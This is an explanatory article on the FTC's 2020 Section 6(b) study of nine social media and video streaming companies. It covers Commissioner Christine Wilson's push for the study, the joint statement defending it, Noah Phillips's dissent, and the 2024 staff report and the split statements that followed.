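# Christine S. Wilson and the joint statement backing the FTC's 2020 study of social media companies

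## The 2020 study and how Wilson came to back it

On 14 December 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine social media and video streaming companies to explain how they collect personal data, target advertising and hold users' attention. The FTC is the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, and was then led by up to five commissioners, who voted on its actions. Four of the five voted for the orders, and Noah Phillips, a Republican, voted against them. Christine S. Wilson, also a Republican, voted for the orders and joined two Democrats in a statement defending the study. She had been asking for a study of this kind for more than a year.

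### The orders and the vote

The orders went to Amazon, ByteDance (which operates TikTok), Discord, Facebook, Reddit, Snap, Twitter, WhatsApp and YouTube. Each company had 45 days from the day it received its order to respond. In its press release the FTC gave five subjects on which it wanted information:

- how the services collect, use, track, estimate or derive personal and demographic information;
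- how they decide which ads and other content consumers see;
- whether they run personal information through algorithms or other data analysis;
- how they measure and study users' engagement, and what they do to increase it;
- how their practices affect children and teenagers.

The press release issued that day lists Amazon where the commissioners who defended the study listed Twitch. Both names refer to the same recipient, since Amazon owns Twitch, a live-streaming service. When the results came out four years later, Khan (2024), then the FTC's chair, listed Amazon among the companies studied as the "operator of Twitch" in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*.

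Wilson, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter signed the two-page *Joint Statement of FTC Commissioners Chopra, Slaughter, and Wilson* (2020), in which they called the industry "dangerously opaque". A second copy on the FTC's website has the same text but is dated 4 December. Wilson had taken office in September 2018. She had previously worked at the agency as chief of staff to Timothy Muris, FTC chairman under George W. Bush, according to CPI (2019), a competition policy publication. Chopra, a Democrat, had joined her in calling for such a study in February 2020. Slaughter, also a Democrat, had come to the FTC in May 2018 after a career on Capitol Hill. In January 2021, Broadband Breakfast, a news site on internet policy, reported that President Biden had made her acting chair.

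In the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips* (2020), Phillips objected chiefly to the breadth of the orders. He was sceptical of new privacy rules in general. In a discussion recorded in Brookings' *The Role of the Federal Trade Commission in Privacy and Beyond* (2019), Slaughter said that he tended to conclude from the importance of competition that the country should have no new privacy regime.

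Chairman Joseph Simons, a Republican, voted for the orders but did not sign the joint statement, and the press release mentions no separate statement by him. He had been planning a study of technology companies' data practices since at least early 2019, which is the best clue to his reasons.

### What a Section 6(b) order can do

The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *FTC Releases Findings From Investigation of Social Media & Streaming Companies* (2024), the provision lets the agency require "annual or special" reports, or written answers to specific questions, about a company's business, conduct, practices, management and relations with other firms. Phillips said the orders were like subpoenas, except that the FTC issues them outside any law enforcement investigation.

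In an investigation, FTC staff look for a breach of the law by a particular company, and the case may end in a lawsuit or a settlement. A study needs no suspicion of wrongdoing. According to Phillips, Congress gave the FTC the power to conduct studies so that it could inform its commissioners, support recommendations for legislation and produce public reports. He cited an FTC report on electric and gas utilities, finished in 1935, which led to the laws that created the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a 1964 staff report on cigarette advertising, which helped bring about the first health warnings that Congress required. In practice, though, a study can lead to enforcement. In *FTC 6(b) Orders Start a Broad Investigation of Privacy Practices* (2020), lawyers at the firm Wiley Rein warned clients that the FTC could follow the study with investigations of single companies, or with rules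 where it had the authority to make them.

The FTC cannot reveal nonpublic information that it obtains from the recipients, so it has usually described companies' practices as a group, without saying which company does what. The choice of recipients and questions therefore matters, because a grouped report works best if the companies have answered roughly the same questions about roughly the same activities. Recipients also typically negotiate with the FTC to narrow what they must produce.

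The study covered nine companies largely because of the Paperwork Reduction Act. An agency that wants to ask ten or more parties the same questions must generally first take public comment and submit its plan to the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which checks whether the questions are useful, whether they duplicate others and how heavy a burden they impose. This process can improve a study, but it takes time. The FTC published notices in August 1999, November 1999 and April 2000 for its September 2000 report on the marketing of violent entertainment to children. The requirement normally doesn't apply to fewer than ten recipients, unless they make up all or most of an industry.

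Like the social media study, which went to nine companies, the FTC's other studies of these years stayed under the limit. One on broadband providers' privacy practices, opened in March 2019, went to seven companies, and one on technology mergers in February 2020 went to five. Phillips still criticized his colleagues for the choice of nine.

### The calls for a study, 2019 to 2020

After a Senate hearing in November 2018, Simons told members of the Commerce Committee in written answers that the FTC was planning to use Section 6(b) to gather information from technology companies, so the idea was not originally Wilson's. The following March, *FTC to Use 6(b) Authority to Examine Tech Companies' Data Practices* (2019) reported that he had not yet chosen the companies or the focus. When the FTC issued the orders, the advocacy group Public Knowledge took them to be part of the study Simons had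 previewed.

Others wanted to choose the study's focus for him. In July 2019 the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz wrote to all five commissioners to ask for a Section 6(b) study of how the major technology companies curate content, which means choosing and ranking, mostly by algorithm, what each user sees. Their letter is printed in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senators Hawley and Cruz Ask FTC to Investigate Tech Censorship Practices* (2019). The senators believed that the companies were censoring some speech and amplifying other speech by means nobody outside could inspect. Children's advocates wanted a different study. The FTC was reviewing its rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the collection of data from children under 13, and 31 groups argued in the Consumer Federation of America's *Request for Public Comment on the Federal Trade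 Commission's Implementation* (2019) that it should first use Section 6(b) to learn how digital advertising treats children.

Wilson made her own request in October 2019, when an Axios reporter interviewed her for the C-SPAN programme "The Communicators". She supported a study of children's data and, according to Axios' *Republican FTC commissioner seeks social media inquiry*, also wanted the FTC to find out how social media companies collect, share and make money from information, how that information feeds their algorithms, and how the algorithms curate and promote content. "I think the more we know in this area, the better," she said. She also said that the FTC would need further clearance to question ten or more companies.

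Wilson was asking how the collection of data drives the ranking of speech. Others were treating the two subjects separately, with privacy advocates worried about data collection and Hawley and Cruz worried about ranking. At Brookings on 28 October she again complained of "significant opacity" about what companies do with consumers' data, though the remedy she discussed there was a federal privacy law.

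The first big Section 6(b) study of technology companies to follow was about acquisitions. In February 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to report on past acquisitions that had been too small to require advance notice to the government. In *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson, Joined by Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Wilson and Chopra (2020) supported that study and suggested that health care should come next. In their last paragraph, on consumer protection, they wrote that they "reiterate our call" for the FTC to give priority to studies of privacy and data security at technology companies, including social media platforms.

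They asked whether content curation and targeted advertising (advertising chosen for a person from data about that person) affect how much data companies collect, use and share, and how making money from data shapes the algorithms behind both. These effects can form a loop. A company that earns its money from targeted advertising has a reason to gather more data, which it can use to refine the algorithms that choose both ads and posts. If the refined algorithms keep people on the service for longer, those people generate more data. In October Wilson had mostly described how data shapes the algorithms. The February text, which also carried a Democrat's name, added the effect of curation and advertising on data collection.

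The word "reiterate" suggests that the two had made the call together before. If they did, there is little record of it. The December 2020 joint statement has a footnote on the study's history, and the earliest document it lists is this same February statement. The clearest earlier request is in Wilson's C-SPAN interview, where she spoke only for herself.

### The executive order and the Senate hearing

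On 28 May 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13925, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Online Censorship* (2020). In it he accused online platforms of "selective censorship" and objected to Twitter's warning labels on some tweets. Most of the order concerned Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the law that shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post and for removing material in good faith. Section 4 was addressed to the FTC and relied on the agency's ordinary power over unfair or deceptive business practices. The reasoning was that a platform may be deceiving its customers if it restricts speech in ways that do not match its public promises.

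The order told the FTC to "consider" acting against such practices and publishing a report on complaints about the largest platforms. The wording could hardly go further, because the FTC is an independent agency. The White House said it would pass on complaints from an online form, which had drawn more than 16,000 within weeks in 2019. A Wiley Rein lawyer and former FTC official called the effort an "awkward fit" in *How Will the FTC Respond to Pressures to Regulate Social Media?* (2020), because the FTC does not generally examine which speakers or content a private company allows.

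On 9 June, Wilson responded on Twitter by calling for a study of technology companies, including social media platforms. This was milder than the enforcement Trump had in mind, and the order did not list a Section 6(b) study. According to the Wiley Rein post, she emphasized algorithms whose workings may not be transparent, a concern that Chopra shared and that Slaughter had raised separately.

Phillips directly linked the study to the executive order. He wrote in his dissent that the December orders "reflect that call" of June, including their questions about content moderation, which means platforms' decisions to remove, limit or label what users post. He may well be right about those questions. But Wilson had asked for the core of the study more than seven months before Trump signed the executive order. In October 2019 she was talking about the curation and promotion of content, and the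 remarks Axios quoted did not mention removal. Her interest therefore did not begin with the executive order, though the dates don't fully settle her motives, since the letter from Hawley and Cruz had reached the commissioners that July.

The question came up in public on 5 August 2020, when all five commissioners testified by video before the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's transcript, *Oversight of the Federal Trade Commission* (2023), records its Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, asking Simons what the FTC had done about the executive order. Simons answered that it had done nothing, and that its authority covered commercial speech but not "political content curation". Chopra set the order aside and attacked advertising built on surveillance, which he thought inconsistent with the purpose of Section 230.

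Wilson then asked to comment and read out remarks by Jerrold Nadler, the Democratic chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, who had asked a week earlier whether the chance to make money affects which news Google's algorithm shows people. She said there was concern about content curation because social media companies now supplied a significant portion of Americans with their news, and she reminded the senators of the study that she and Chopra had requested. This approach avoided the obstacle Simons had just described. The FTC could not judge whether a platform's ranking was politically fair, but how a company earns money from data and how that affects its algorithms are commercial questions.

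Wicker asked whether the FTC had authorised such studies. "Nothing has been publicly announced, Senator," Wilson replied. In *FTC Commissioners Weigh In on Prominent Topics at Oversight Hearing* (2020), Wiley Rein's lawyers drew attention to the word "publicly" by putting it in quotation marks, and added that an industry-wide inquiry would not be surprising.

### A majority forms

Pressure for a study also kept coming from outside the FTC, and from both parties. In May 2020, three Republican and three Democratic senators asked for a study of children's data in educational technology and digital advertising, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley Joins Bipartisan Call* (2020). By September, discussion had turned to what the coming studies should cover. In EPIC's *Importance of Studying Data-Driven Bias and Discrimination* (2020), 27 civil rights and consumer groups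 urged the commissioners to examine discrimination in "any and all forthcoming" Section 6(b) investigations.

Later that month, Slaughter appeared on the same C-SPAN programme that Wilson had used the year before. She described an "enormously opaque black box" that takes in people's data and puts out targeted content, both political and commercial. She said at least three of the five commissioners, a majority that included her, thought it would be "a great idea" to use the FTC's subpoena power on targeted advertising, according to MediaPost's *FTC's Slaughter* (2020). The article does not name the other two, but the joint statement's footnote cites it directly after the Wilson–Chopra statement of February, and the three who signed in December were Slaughter, Wilson and Chopra.

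The three commissioners backed the study for different reasons. Wilson had criticised content moderation algorithms for leading to bias, Wiley Rein's lawyers wrote after the vote, while Chopra objected to what he called "mass surveillance" for the sake of advertising, and Slaughter to algorithms that produce inaccurate or biased results. The orders included questions on each commissioner's concerns, which may be partly why they contained more than 50 specifications.

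## What the joint statement argued

Chopra and colleagues began their statement of 14 December 2020 by describing how much people had come to depend on social media and video streaming. Many Americans were working, socializing and attending school online because of the pandemic, and the commissioners called the services "almost unavoidable". Yet the companies kept their decisions about consumers and consumer data secret.

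The commissioners wrote that the industry's products "may have launched" to connect people or foster creativity, but that over the following decades the industry had moved from supporting what users do to making money from it. They attributed the change to growing intrusion into private life. Several companies, they said, had exploited their ability to watch users so successfully that they were now among the most profitable in the world.

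The commissioners claimed that no earlier industry had been able to watch people and profit from it to this degree. Because people always carry their phones, the companies can use their apps to monitor where users go, whom they deal with and what they do. Yet policymakers and the public "know so little about companies that know so much about us". The commissioners concluded that the FTC should require answers. They called the study "just a step" towards clarity and said they expected the companies to comply quickly and fully.

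Some of the language looks like Chopra's. On the day of the announcement, he wrote on Twitter, in posts that the privacy blog PogoWasRight reproduced, that the FTC had ordered companies to detail their "user surveillance and behavioral advertising practices". The last paragraph, which praises the FTC's "perennial pursuit of learning", looks more clearly like Wilson's. She used the same phrase about another social media study in *Oral Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2023). None of this proves who drafted which parts, and all three signed the whole text.

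### What the commissioners wanted to learn

The commissioners listed eight things they wanted the study to uncover. The FTC published a sample order with its announcement, and *FTC Seeks Information Regarding Companies' Data Collection, Use, and Advertising Practices*, by Gonzalez, Rhee and colleagues at the law firm Paul, Weiss, summarizes the order's 53 requests. The table compares the commissioners' list with that summary, not with the order itself.

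| What the commissioners wanted to know | Related requests in the summary | Match |
|---|---|---|
| How many users there are and how active | Numbers of active and registered users worldwide, by age, race or ethnicity and country; their comments, views, posts and interactions with ads | Close |
| What companies know about users and how they found out | The top 1,000 user attributes that each service tracks or derives; purchases of data on shopping, online and offline | Close |
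| What companies infer about users | Use of demographic information to draw inferences; measures of how accurate the attributes are | Close |
| What companies do to keep users engaged | Tools for studying and increasing engagement; the effect of negative interactions such as blocking | Close |
| How business models influence what people see and hear, whom they talk to and what they share | The influence of advertising goals on how users' posts appear; metrics for promoting content; content moderation policies | Partial |
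| How companies target and categorize children and families | Systems for identifying children and teenagers; strategies for increasing their use; parental consent; use of family status in data analysis | Close for children, looser for families |
| Whether companies subject people to "social engineering experiments" | No request about experiments; the nearest concern research on engagement and tests of algorithms' impact | Loose |
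| What the companies' financial incentives are | Revenue for each service; the dollar value of users; ad pricing; budgets and projections | Close, though the requests go much wider |

The commissioners did not define "social engineering experiments". They presumably meant tests in which a company changes what some people see in order to learn how their behaviour changes. Gonzalez and colleagues list no request about experiments, but they were condensing a long document and may have left one out. Even without such a request, a company that had tried two versions of a feed on different users might have had to describe the trial under engagement research. The summary does not distinguish such routine product testing from whatever the commissioners found sinister.

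The question about business models asks how a company's advertising goals affect the presentation of users' posts, which is very close to what Wilson had wanted to know since 2019. The answer, however, would consist of the company's own descriptions, metrics and documents, which could show what the company was trying to achieve. To show how much its business model changed what Americans saw or whom they talked to, the FTC would have needed a comparison, such as one between feeds ranked with and without regard to advertising revenue. Gonzalez and colleagues describe no such comparison.

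The FTC also asked about matters the commissioners did not raise. It asked how outside researchers could get access to personal information, how companies dealt with harm from inaccurate data, and whether changes they made to comply with the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, applied only to European users.

### Assertions and open questions

The commissioners stated as fact that social media and video streaming companies "follow users everywhere", that the industry increasingly intrudes into private life and that some firms had exploited their powers of surveillance. These claims are contested, and the commissioners offered no evidence for them. Their only footnote concerns the history of the study.

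The commissioners were more careful about what the companies do with the data. After describing what phone apps make possible, they asked "But to what end?" They then asked whether the companies build psychological profiles, predict behaviour, manipulate what users experience to sell ads, or promote content to capture attention or "shape discourse". It is therefore a misreading to cite the statement as an FTC finding that social media companies manipulate their users. The question about prediction hardly needed a study, since choosing an ad for a particular person already involves predicting what that person will respond to, but the questions about manipulation and discourse were much more open.

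In their February 2020 statement, Wilson and Chopra had mostly used more neutral language. They asked "whether and, if so, how" curation and advertising affect data collection, which left open the possibility that they don't. In December, the commissioners wanted to understand "how business models influence" what Americans hear and see, which assumes that they do. However, in February Wilson and Chopra also asked simply "how" making money from data affects algorithms, and in December the commissioners asked "whether" companies were running social engineering experiments. The February request does not mention surveillance, while the December text uses the word or a variant of it three times.

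So the commissioners did prejudge part of what they were setting out to study. They could fairly assume that these companies collect a great deal of data and use it to sell advertising, because the useful questions were how much, by what means and with what effects. But the words "exploit" and "intrusion" treat the collection as an injury before the FTC had established its extent or asked what users receive in return. The commissioners also did not mention that advertising pays for services that people use without charge. In *FTC 6(b) Orders Start a Broad Investigation of Privacy Practices*, Wiley Rein's lawyers wrote that the FTC had often avoided criticizing particular business models, but that both the statement and the breadth of the requests showed scepticism about the benefits of some of the companies' practices.

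The damage was probably modest. The companies had to answer the orders, and the FTC used neutral verbs such as "collect", "use" and "track" in its own list of subjects. The study had no defendant who could lose a case because of the commissioners' opinions. Still, a company that expects hostile readers has a reason to answer defensively, and a sceptic can more easily dismiss findings that match what three of the five commissioners had already said.

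### Whether secrecy justifies compulsion

Legally, the FTC needs very little reason to demand a report. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and an appeals court had enforced the order. Some years later, the FTC demanded detailed reports to check compliance, and two companies refused. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court, upheld the demand. He wrote that an agency may check that corporate behaviour is consistent with the law and the public interest, even out of "nothing more than official curiosity". He also required that the inquiry fall within the agency's authority, the demand not be too indefinite, and the information be reasonably relevant.

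Jackson was dealing with companies already under a court decree rather than a study of an industry, but the case still supports the FTC here. The salt companies had argued that the agency could use Section 6 only for general economic surveys, and the Court held that the FTC could also use it for enforcement. A study of social media companies' practices is much closer to the surveys that the salt companies conceded were allowed.

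As a policy argument, secrecy alone would justify ordering most companies to explain themselves to the FTC, which few people would want. Most companies keep their plans and product designs private, often for good reasons. The commissioners' case works only if secrecy is combined with their other premises, that the services are hard to avoid and that the companies know an unusual amount about their users. If people cannot easily leave a service and cannot see what it does with their data, their staying is weak evidence that they accept its terms, so an outside inspection is more valuable than it would be for an ordinary business with secrets. The commissioners stated these premises but did not connect them in this way.

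The commissioners also did not explain why the FTC could not rely on voluntary answers. Jackson had suggested one reason in 1950, when he remarked that the parties best placed to supply such information are also the "most interested in not doing so". The commissioners later got some support from Samuel Levine, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection. In a preface to *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), the staff report on the study, he complained that many of the companies had given limited or incomplete answers, and that the FTC got enough information only by threatening court action. Levine was not a neutral witness, but companies that resisted a binding order would be unlikely to volunteer more in reply to a letter. He also wrote that the companies often could not identify all the data points they collected, so some of what the commissioners took for secrecy may have been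 the companies' ignorance of their own systems. An order can reveal such ignorance, but it cannot make companies provide information they do not have.

All this supports requiring the companies to answer questions about their data practices, but it does not show how many questions the FTC should have asked, which was the main dispute with Phillips.

### What the commissioners left out

The commissioners did not accuse any company of breaking the law or propose a rule, legislation or other remedy. They wrote only that research informs the FTC's "policy and enforcement approaches". This restraint makes sense for a study, because choosing a remedy in advance would have made the prejudgment worse. The restraint probably also made it easier for a Republican and two Democrats to sign the same text.

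The commissioners mentioned algorithms only once in the joint statement, in a list of subjects on which "critical questions" had gone unanswered, and never mentioned artificial intelligence. This is odd because Wilson and Slaughter had often talked about algorithms before. The FTC's orders to the companies make up for much of this omission. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, the FTC asked the companies to identify all the algorithms they used, the sources of the personal information that went into them, the people responsible for testing them and whether anyone checked them for bias. By 2024 the staff had given a chapter of their report to "Algorithms, Data Analytics, or AI".

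The commissioners did not mention content moderation either, though the companies had to describe their policies on it. They also did not mention competition, even though the FTC asked how the companies compete to attract and keep users, as Hunton Privacy Blog's *FTC Issues Orders to Nine Social Media and Video Streaming Service Companies* (2020) noted, and how hard it is for users to switch to another service. If switching is hard, that would support the commissioners' opening claim that the services are almost unavoidable, so the omission weakened their case.

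Public Knowledge welcomed the study mainly on competition grounds. Charlotte Slaiman, its competition policy director, said the FTC should find out how access to consumer data, and the movement of that data within and between companies, entrenches dominant firms such as Google and Facebook. Other supporters in December 2020 stressed secrecy or children. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called a systematic study "long overdue" in *Warner on FTC Decision to Launch Sweeping Study* (2020). Edward Markey, another Democratic senator, was glad that the FTC had "heeded" his calls for questions about children and teenagers, according to his office's *Study will include special attention to how online platforms impact children* (2020).

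Two advocates responded in Fairplay's *Federal Trade Commission announces a data collection investigation* (2020). Josh Golin of the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood expected the study to prepare the ground for "evidence-based policies" to protect young people. Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy said the FTC was "finally holding the social media and online video giants accountable". Chester's claim was premature, since the orders only required the companies to provide information.

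## Phillips's dissent, tested against the 2024 report

Phillips wrote that he would "gladly join" his colleagues if the orders to the social media companies had kept to the subject of the authorizing resolution, which was the companies' privacy policies, procedures and practices. He objected to the orders' breadth, describing an "undisciplined foray" into many subjects, with more than 50 specifications (numbered demands for information), most of them in several parts. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the online advertising trade body, agreed with him, though its members had an obvious interest in a narrower inquiry.

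### The case for a narrower study

Phillips's best example was Specification 12, a demand for all documents relating to the strategies or plans of the company "or any other Person". It covered research and development, marketing, cost-cutting, plans to enter or leave a line of business, presentations to the board, budgets and financial projections. Some of these documents would bear on privacy. A plan to attract more teenagers to an app might show what the company knows about them. But the demand would also cover a memo on cheaper servers. Phillips thought the request would suit an antitrust investigation, but that in a privacy study it was "invasive government overreach". He added that the burden would be "very real" for smaller companies such as Reddit and Discord.

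Phillips's more important argument was that the orders' breadth would damage the study itself. Each company would negotiate its own narrower version, so the FTC might learn a lot about one company's advertising and little about its algorithms, and the reverse for another. It could then publish little of use about the companies as a group. Phillips accepted that most of the topics were reasonable, perhaps for separate studies, so his colleagues could not answer him by showing that each question was worth asking.

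Chopra, Slaughter and Wilson did not reply to Phillips in the joint statement. They implied that the subjects belong together because a company's business model explains why it collects data and tries to hold people's attention. That is a good reason to ask about advertising revenue and engagement, but it does not justify demanding every strategic plan. The FTC staff's 2024 report has chapters on data practices, advertising, algorithms, and children and teenagers, and about a page on competition. The strategy documents may have helped the staff understand the companies, but little in the published findings seems to depend on such a broad demand.

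Phillips also asked why the FTC needed more information about children when it had just received nearly 200,000 comments in its review of the children's privacy rule. This objection was less persuasive, because members of the public commenting on what they want from a rule cannot say how a company handles children's data internally.

### Nine unlike companies

Phillips saw no clear logic in the choice of recipients. Some had "strikingly different business models", while the FTC had left out Apple, LinkedIn, Tumblr, Parler and others with practices similar to those of the nine. He contrasted this with the FTC's narrower study of broadband providers. The only benefit he saw was that the FTC could pick famous companies and, by stopping at nine, avoid review under the Paperwork Reduction Act. He thought public comment and White House review would have helped trim the vague and excessive specifications.

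The commissioners who supported the study did not explain the number of companies in their joint statement. Four years later, the FTC staff wrote in a footnote that the agency had wanted "a more timely study and report", and the number chosen let it skip the review. By that standard the choice looks poor, because the report appeared three years and nine months after the orders. The FTC's study of violent entertainment, which did go through the review, took about thirteen months from the first public notice to the published report. That study was narrower, however, and orders as broad as those of 2020 might have spent longer in review.

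Staying under the threshold also limited the study in a way Phillips did not mention. To comply with the Act, the FTC told the companies not to seek information from separately incorporated subsidiaries or affiliates, although they had to provide any they already held. The FTC presumably did this because each additional corporation might have counted as another recipient. Several of the nine companies belong to large corporate families, and the staff wrote that they sometimes could not get complete information about a service because another part of the family held it. The gap was serious because the study asked how companies share data with their affiliates.

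Phillips was also right that the companies differed, although Levine's preface described a business model that "varies little across these nine firms". Levine's own staff found that a small number of the companies had no advertising service or advertising revenue, and earned money from subscriptions or other features. At least one company that did carry advertising chose ads by the content on the screen, without targeting individuals. One service showed posts in the order people made them.

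Yet the differences were useful to the study, because the FTC could not have noticed the following pattern among nine companies with the same habits. Companies that bought or received information about users' characteristics from third parties were generally worse at listing the data they held than companies that did not. Bedoya (2024) concluded in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* that the companies most willing to amass private data seemed the least capable of protecting it. But nine companies are too few to establish a general rule, and a company that fails to list its data may still keep it secure.

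### Whether the answers could be compared

The nine companies received identical orders, but their answers varied widely. They reported collecting between five and 135 "user metrics" for each service, such as the number of messages a person sends, with an average of 28. The number of "user attributes", such as interests or language, ranged from none to a number that the FTC staff could not determine. Some companies supplied a short list, some gave only broad categories, and some sent spreadsheets with thousands of entries.

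The companies' answers were worst on data sharing. The FTC had told them to name every third party that received personal information, and to describe what each received and why. None gave a complete list, and some said it was impossible. When the staff asked for clarification, several companies repeated their earlier answers or refused to respond. The staff conceded that they could not offer "generalized findings on the types of Personal Information shared", which is very close to what Phillips had predicted.

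Phillips expected negotiation to cause the gaps, but they may have had another cause. Levine blamed evasive companies, and the staff suspected that some companies did not know where their data went. Outsiders cannot tell how much negotiation contributed without the correspondence between the FTC and the companies. A narrower order might not have prevented the gaps either, because questions about who receives personal data would be central to any privacy study, including the one Phillips wanted. But with fewer questions to pursue, the staff could have pressed harder on these.

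The staff could compare the companies better when the question was specific. For example, they asked whether the companies gave Americans the rights Europeans have under the General Data Protection Regulation. All of the companies let American users see their data, most let them delete it or move it to another service, and very few explicitly let them correct it. Only a few extended all the European protections to Americans.

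As is usual in such studies, the staff did not say which company did what. They referred to "some", "most" or "at least one" of the companies, and warned that each key finding might not apply to all nine. When they gave facts about a named company, such as its number of users, they generally relied on public sources. They reported that at least one company tracked keystrokes inside its app, supposedly to detect fraud and security problems, but because they did not name it, readers cannot use the finding to choose a service. Phillips had foreseen this limit, but a narrow study would have had it too.

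### The cost in privacy staff

Phillips wrote that the people best qualified to read the companies' answers also enforced most federal privacy law. The FTC had repeatedly asked Congress for more of these staff, and had far fewer than its counterparts in France, Ireland and the United Kingdom. He described the study as "trading an effective enforcement program for, well, something very different". His colleagues had written that research informs enforcement, which implies that the time would not be wasted.

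Phillips was right about who would do the work. Bedoya thanked the staff of the Division of Privacy and Identity Protection for preparing the report, and the FTC named three lead attorneys in its press release. But enforcement continued. In 2022 the FTC obtained a $150 million penalty from Twitter for using account security data to target advertising, and in 2023 it pursued Amazon over its Alexa voice assistant and GoodRx over the sharing of health information. "Trading" one programme for the other was therefore an exaggeration. It is impossible to check whether the FTC would have brought more cases without the study, because it has not published the hours its staff spent on the study or a list of cases they had to put aside.

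### Content moderation and curation

The orders asked how the companies moderate content. Phillips considered this a difficult policy question and doubted that it belonged in a privacy study. The majority implied that it did belong, because companies use personal data to decide what people see.

The findings on content curation support the majority. Most companies told the FTC staff that they used algorithms or similar tools to predict what would interest each user. The inputs included what people had watched or searched for, their location, their age and gender (sometimes inferred), and the behaviour of similar users. Several companies acknowledged that past activity and engagement often mattered most. Others did not say which factors mattered most, or claimed that they could not.

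The staff also found a partial answer to Wilson's question of how making money from data affects what people see. Advertising or advertisers' goals played some role in how a few companies presented users' posts. Sometimes this meant keeping unsuitable posts away from an advertisement. At least one company sometimes promoted particular content for commercial reasons, including to meet "minimum commitments to advertisers", a phrase the staff could not explain. This is a limited answer after nearly four years, but a study restricted to the storage and sharing of data would probably have missed it.

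The staff gave content moderation about a page, describing automated tools for finding abuse and spam, stricter standards for children, and exceptions for journalists, artists and documentary makers. Little of this concerned privacy, so Phillips's doubt on this point was reasonable.

The FTC's question about moderation produced very little. Phillips thought the FTC should not have asked it in this study, while Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, thought it should have published an answer. Ferguson pointed out that the orders had asked about moderation, and objected that the staff had ignored what he called pervasive political censorship. He cited the platforms' suppression of reporting on Hunter Biden's laptop before the 2020 election and their bans on Donald Trump while he was president. The laptop episode fell within the study period,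 but the best-known bans on Trump came just after it, in January 2021. The FTC could hardly have settled such disputes in a report that did not name companies.

### What the public learned

The companies' answers covered 2019 and 2020, so the findings were already old when the report appeared in 2024. By then Twitter had a new owner and a new name, and Apple had begun requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other apps and websites. The pandemic had also made 2020 an unusual year for social media. The FTC staff called the findings a "snapshot in time" and wrote many of them in the past tense. The staff also used public materials and the FTC's own experience, but for internal practices they depended largely on what the companies chose to tell them.

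Even so, the staff learned a good deal about how the companies kept and deleted data. All the companies said they followed some practices for this, and most said they had written policies. Only about half of those produced policies specifically on the subject, while the rest sent documents such as general privacy policies and guidelines for law enforcement. Some companies kept data for as long as they had a "business purpose", which could mean forever. All would delete an account on request, but some removed identifying details without erasing the data, and those that erased it still kept some material, such as public posts.

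Most companies shared personal information with affiliates and outside parties. Most had no formal process for vetting every outside recipient, and none described audits to check that recipients obeyed the restrictions on using the data. Some recipients were in China, Hong Kong and elsewhere abroad, which the staff feared could expose Americans' data to foreign governments.

Teenagers received little special protection. No company reported different data-sharing practices for users known to be between 13 and 17, although some limited the ads that teenagers could see. Commissioner Holyoak noted that most companies either refused parents' requests to delete a teenager's data or required the request to come through the teenager's own account.

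The companies fed personal information into algorithms and AI systems by default, sometimes including information about people who had never used the service. Only one claimed to offer users a comprehensive way to opt out. Any choices the others offered were mostly about advertising, and turning off targeted ads would probably not undo what a system had already inferred about a person. People generally could not correct such inferences. One company admitted that its industry had "ignored and/or underinvested in" the possible effects of algorithmic decisions on users.

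Phillips had warned that "the public may not learn much", which proved somewhat too pessimistic. Ferguson wrote that much of the report was already widely known, and noted that a House committee had approved a broad privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022. Yet he thought the added detail about companies' internal policies justified publication. Bedoya also acknowledged that civil society groups, journalists and security researchers had reached similar conclusions, but saw a benefit in bringing those conclusions together with the FTC's authority behind them. Most of the useful detail came from questions about collecting, keeping and sharing data, which Phillips would also have asked in the study he had said he would support.

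### The vote to publish

All five commissioners voted on 19 September 2024 to issue the report, according to the FTC. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republicans, dissented from parts of it. Both noted that the study had begun under Trump, and neither took up Phillips's complaint that the orders were too broad. They objected mainly to the staff's conclusions from the companies' answers and its recommendations to companies.

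Ferguson accepted that mass data collection was dangerous, but rejected the staff's claim that targeted advertising based on sensitive categories could be "extremely harmful" in itself. He argued that such advertising pays for free services, wastes less money than mass advertising and helps new businesses find customers. He thought lawmakers should regulate the collection and sale of data, but not the display of ads to adults. He was wrong to say that the staff gave no examples of sensitive categories, since they listed race, religion, health, sexual orientation and political affiliation. But he was right that their evidence of harm was weak, because the companies' answers could show how they targeted ads but not how often people suffered as a result. The staff therefore relied on outside sources. One of their main examples, a pregnant woman who receives ads for baby products before she has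 told her family, came from a newspaper article about a retailer.

On AI, Ferguson defended algorithms that favour engagement, saying they give people what they want. The staff had cited a Surgeon General's advisory on the risks such systems pose to young people's mental health. Ferguson agreed that heavy use of social media had harmed many teenagers, but wanted Congress to give parents more control. He also opposed the staff's call for comprehensive federal AI legislation, arguing that existing laws covered discrimination and that neither the people building AI nor those who wanted to regulate it really understood it.

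Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, was warmer about the research, praising the staff's "excellent descriptive work." She considered the findings more informative than isolated press investigations or a collection of enforcement cases because they came directly from the companies. She wrote that she would have had nothing to add if the staff had stopped there.

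Holyoak objected to the pages where the staff told companies what they "should" do. The staff had written in a footnote that ignoring a recommendation would not necessarily break the law. She replied that companies under FTC orders or investigation would feel pressure to comply anyway, especially because Levine, who could decide which cases to bring, had written the preface. She also feared for free speech. The staff wanted companies to test their automated systems more strictly for problems such as bias but did not define bias, and she thought companies might respond by suppressing controversial opinions.

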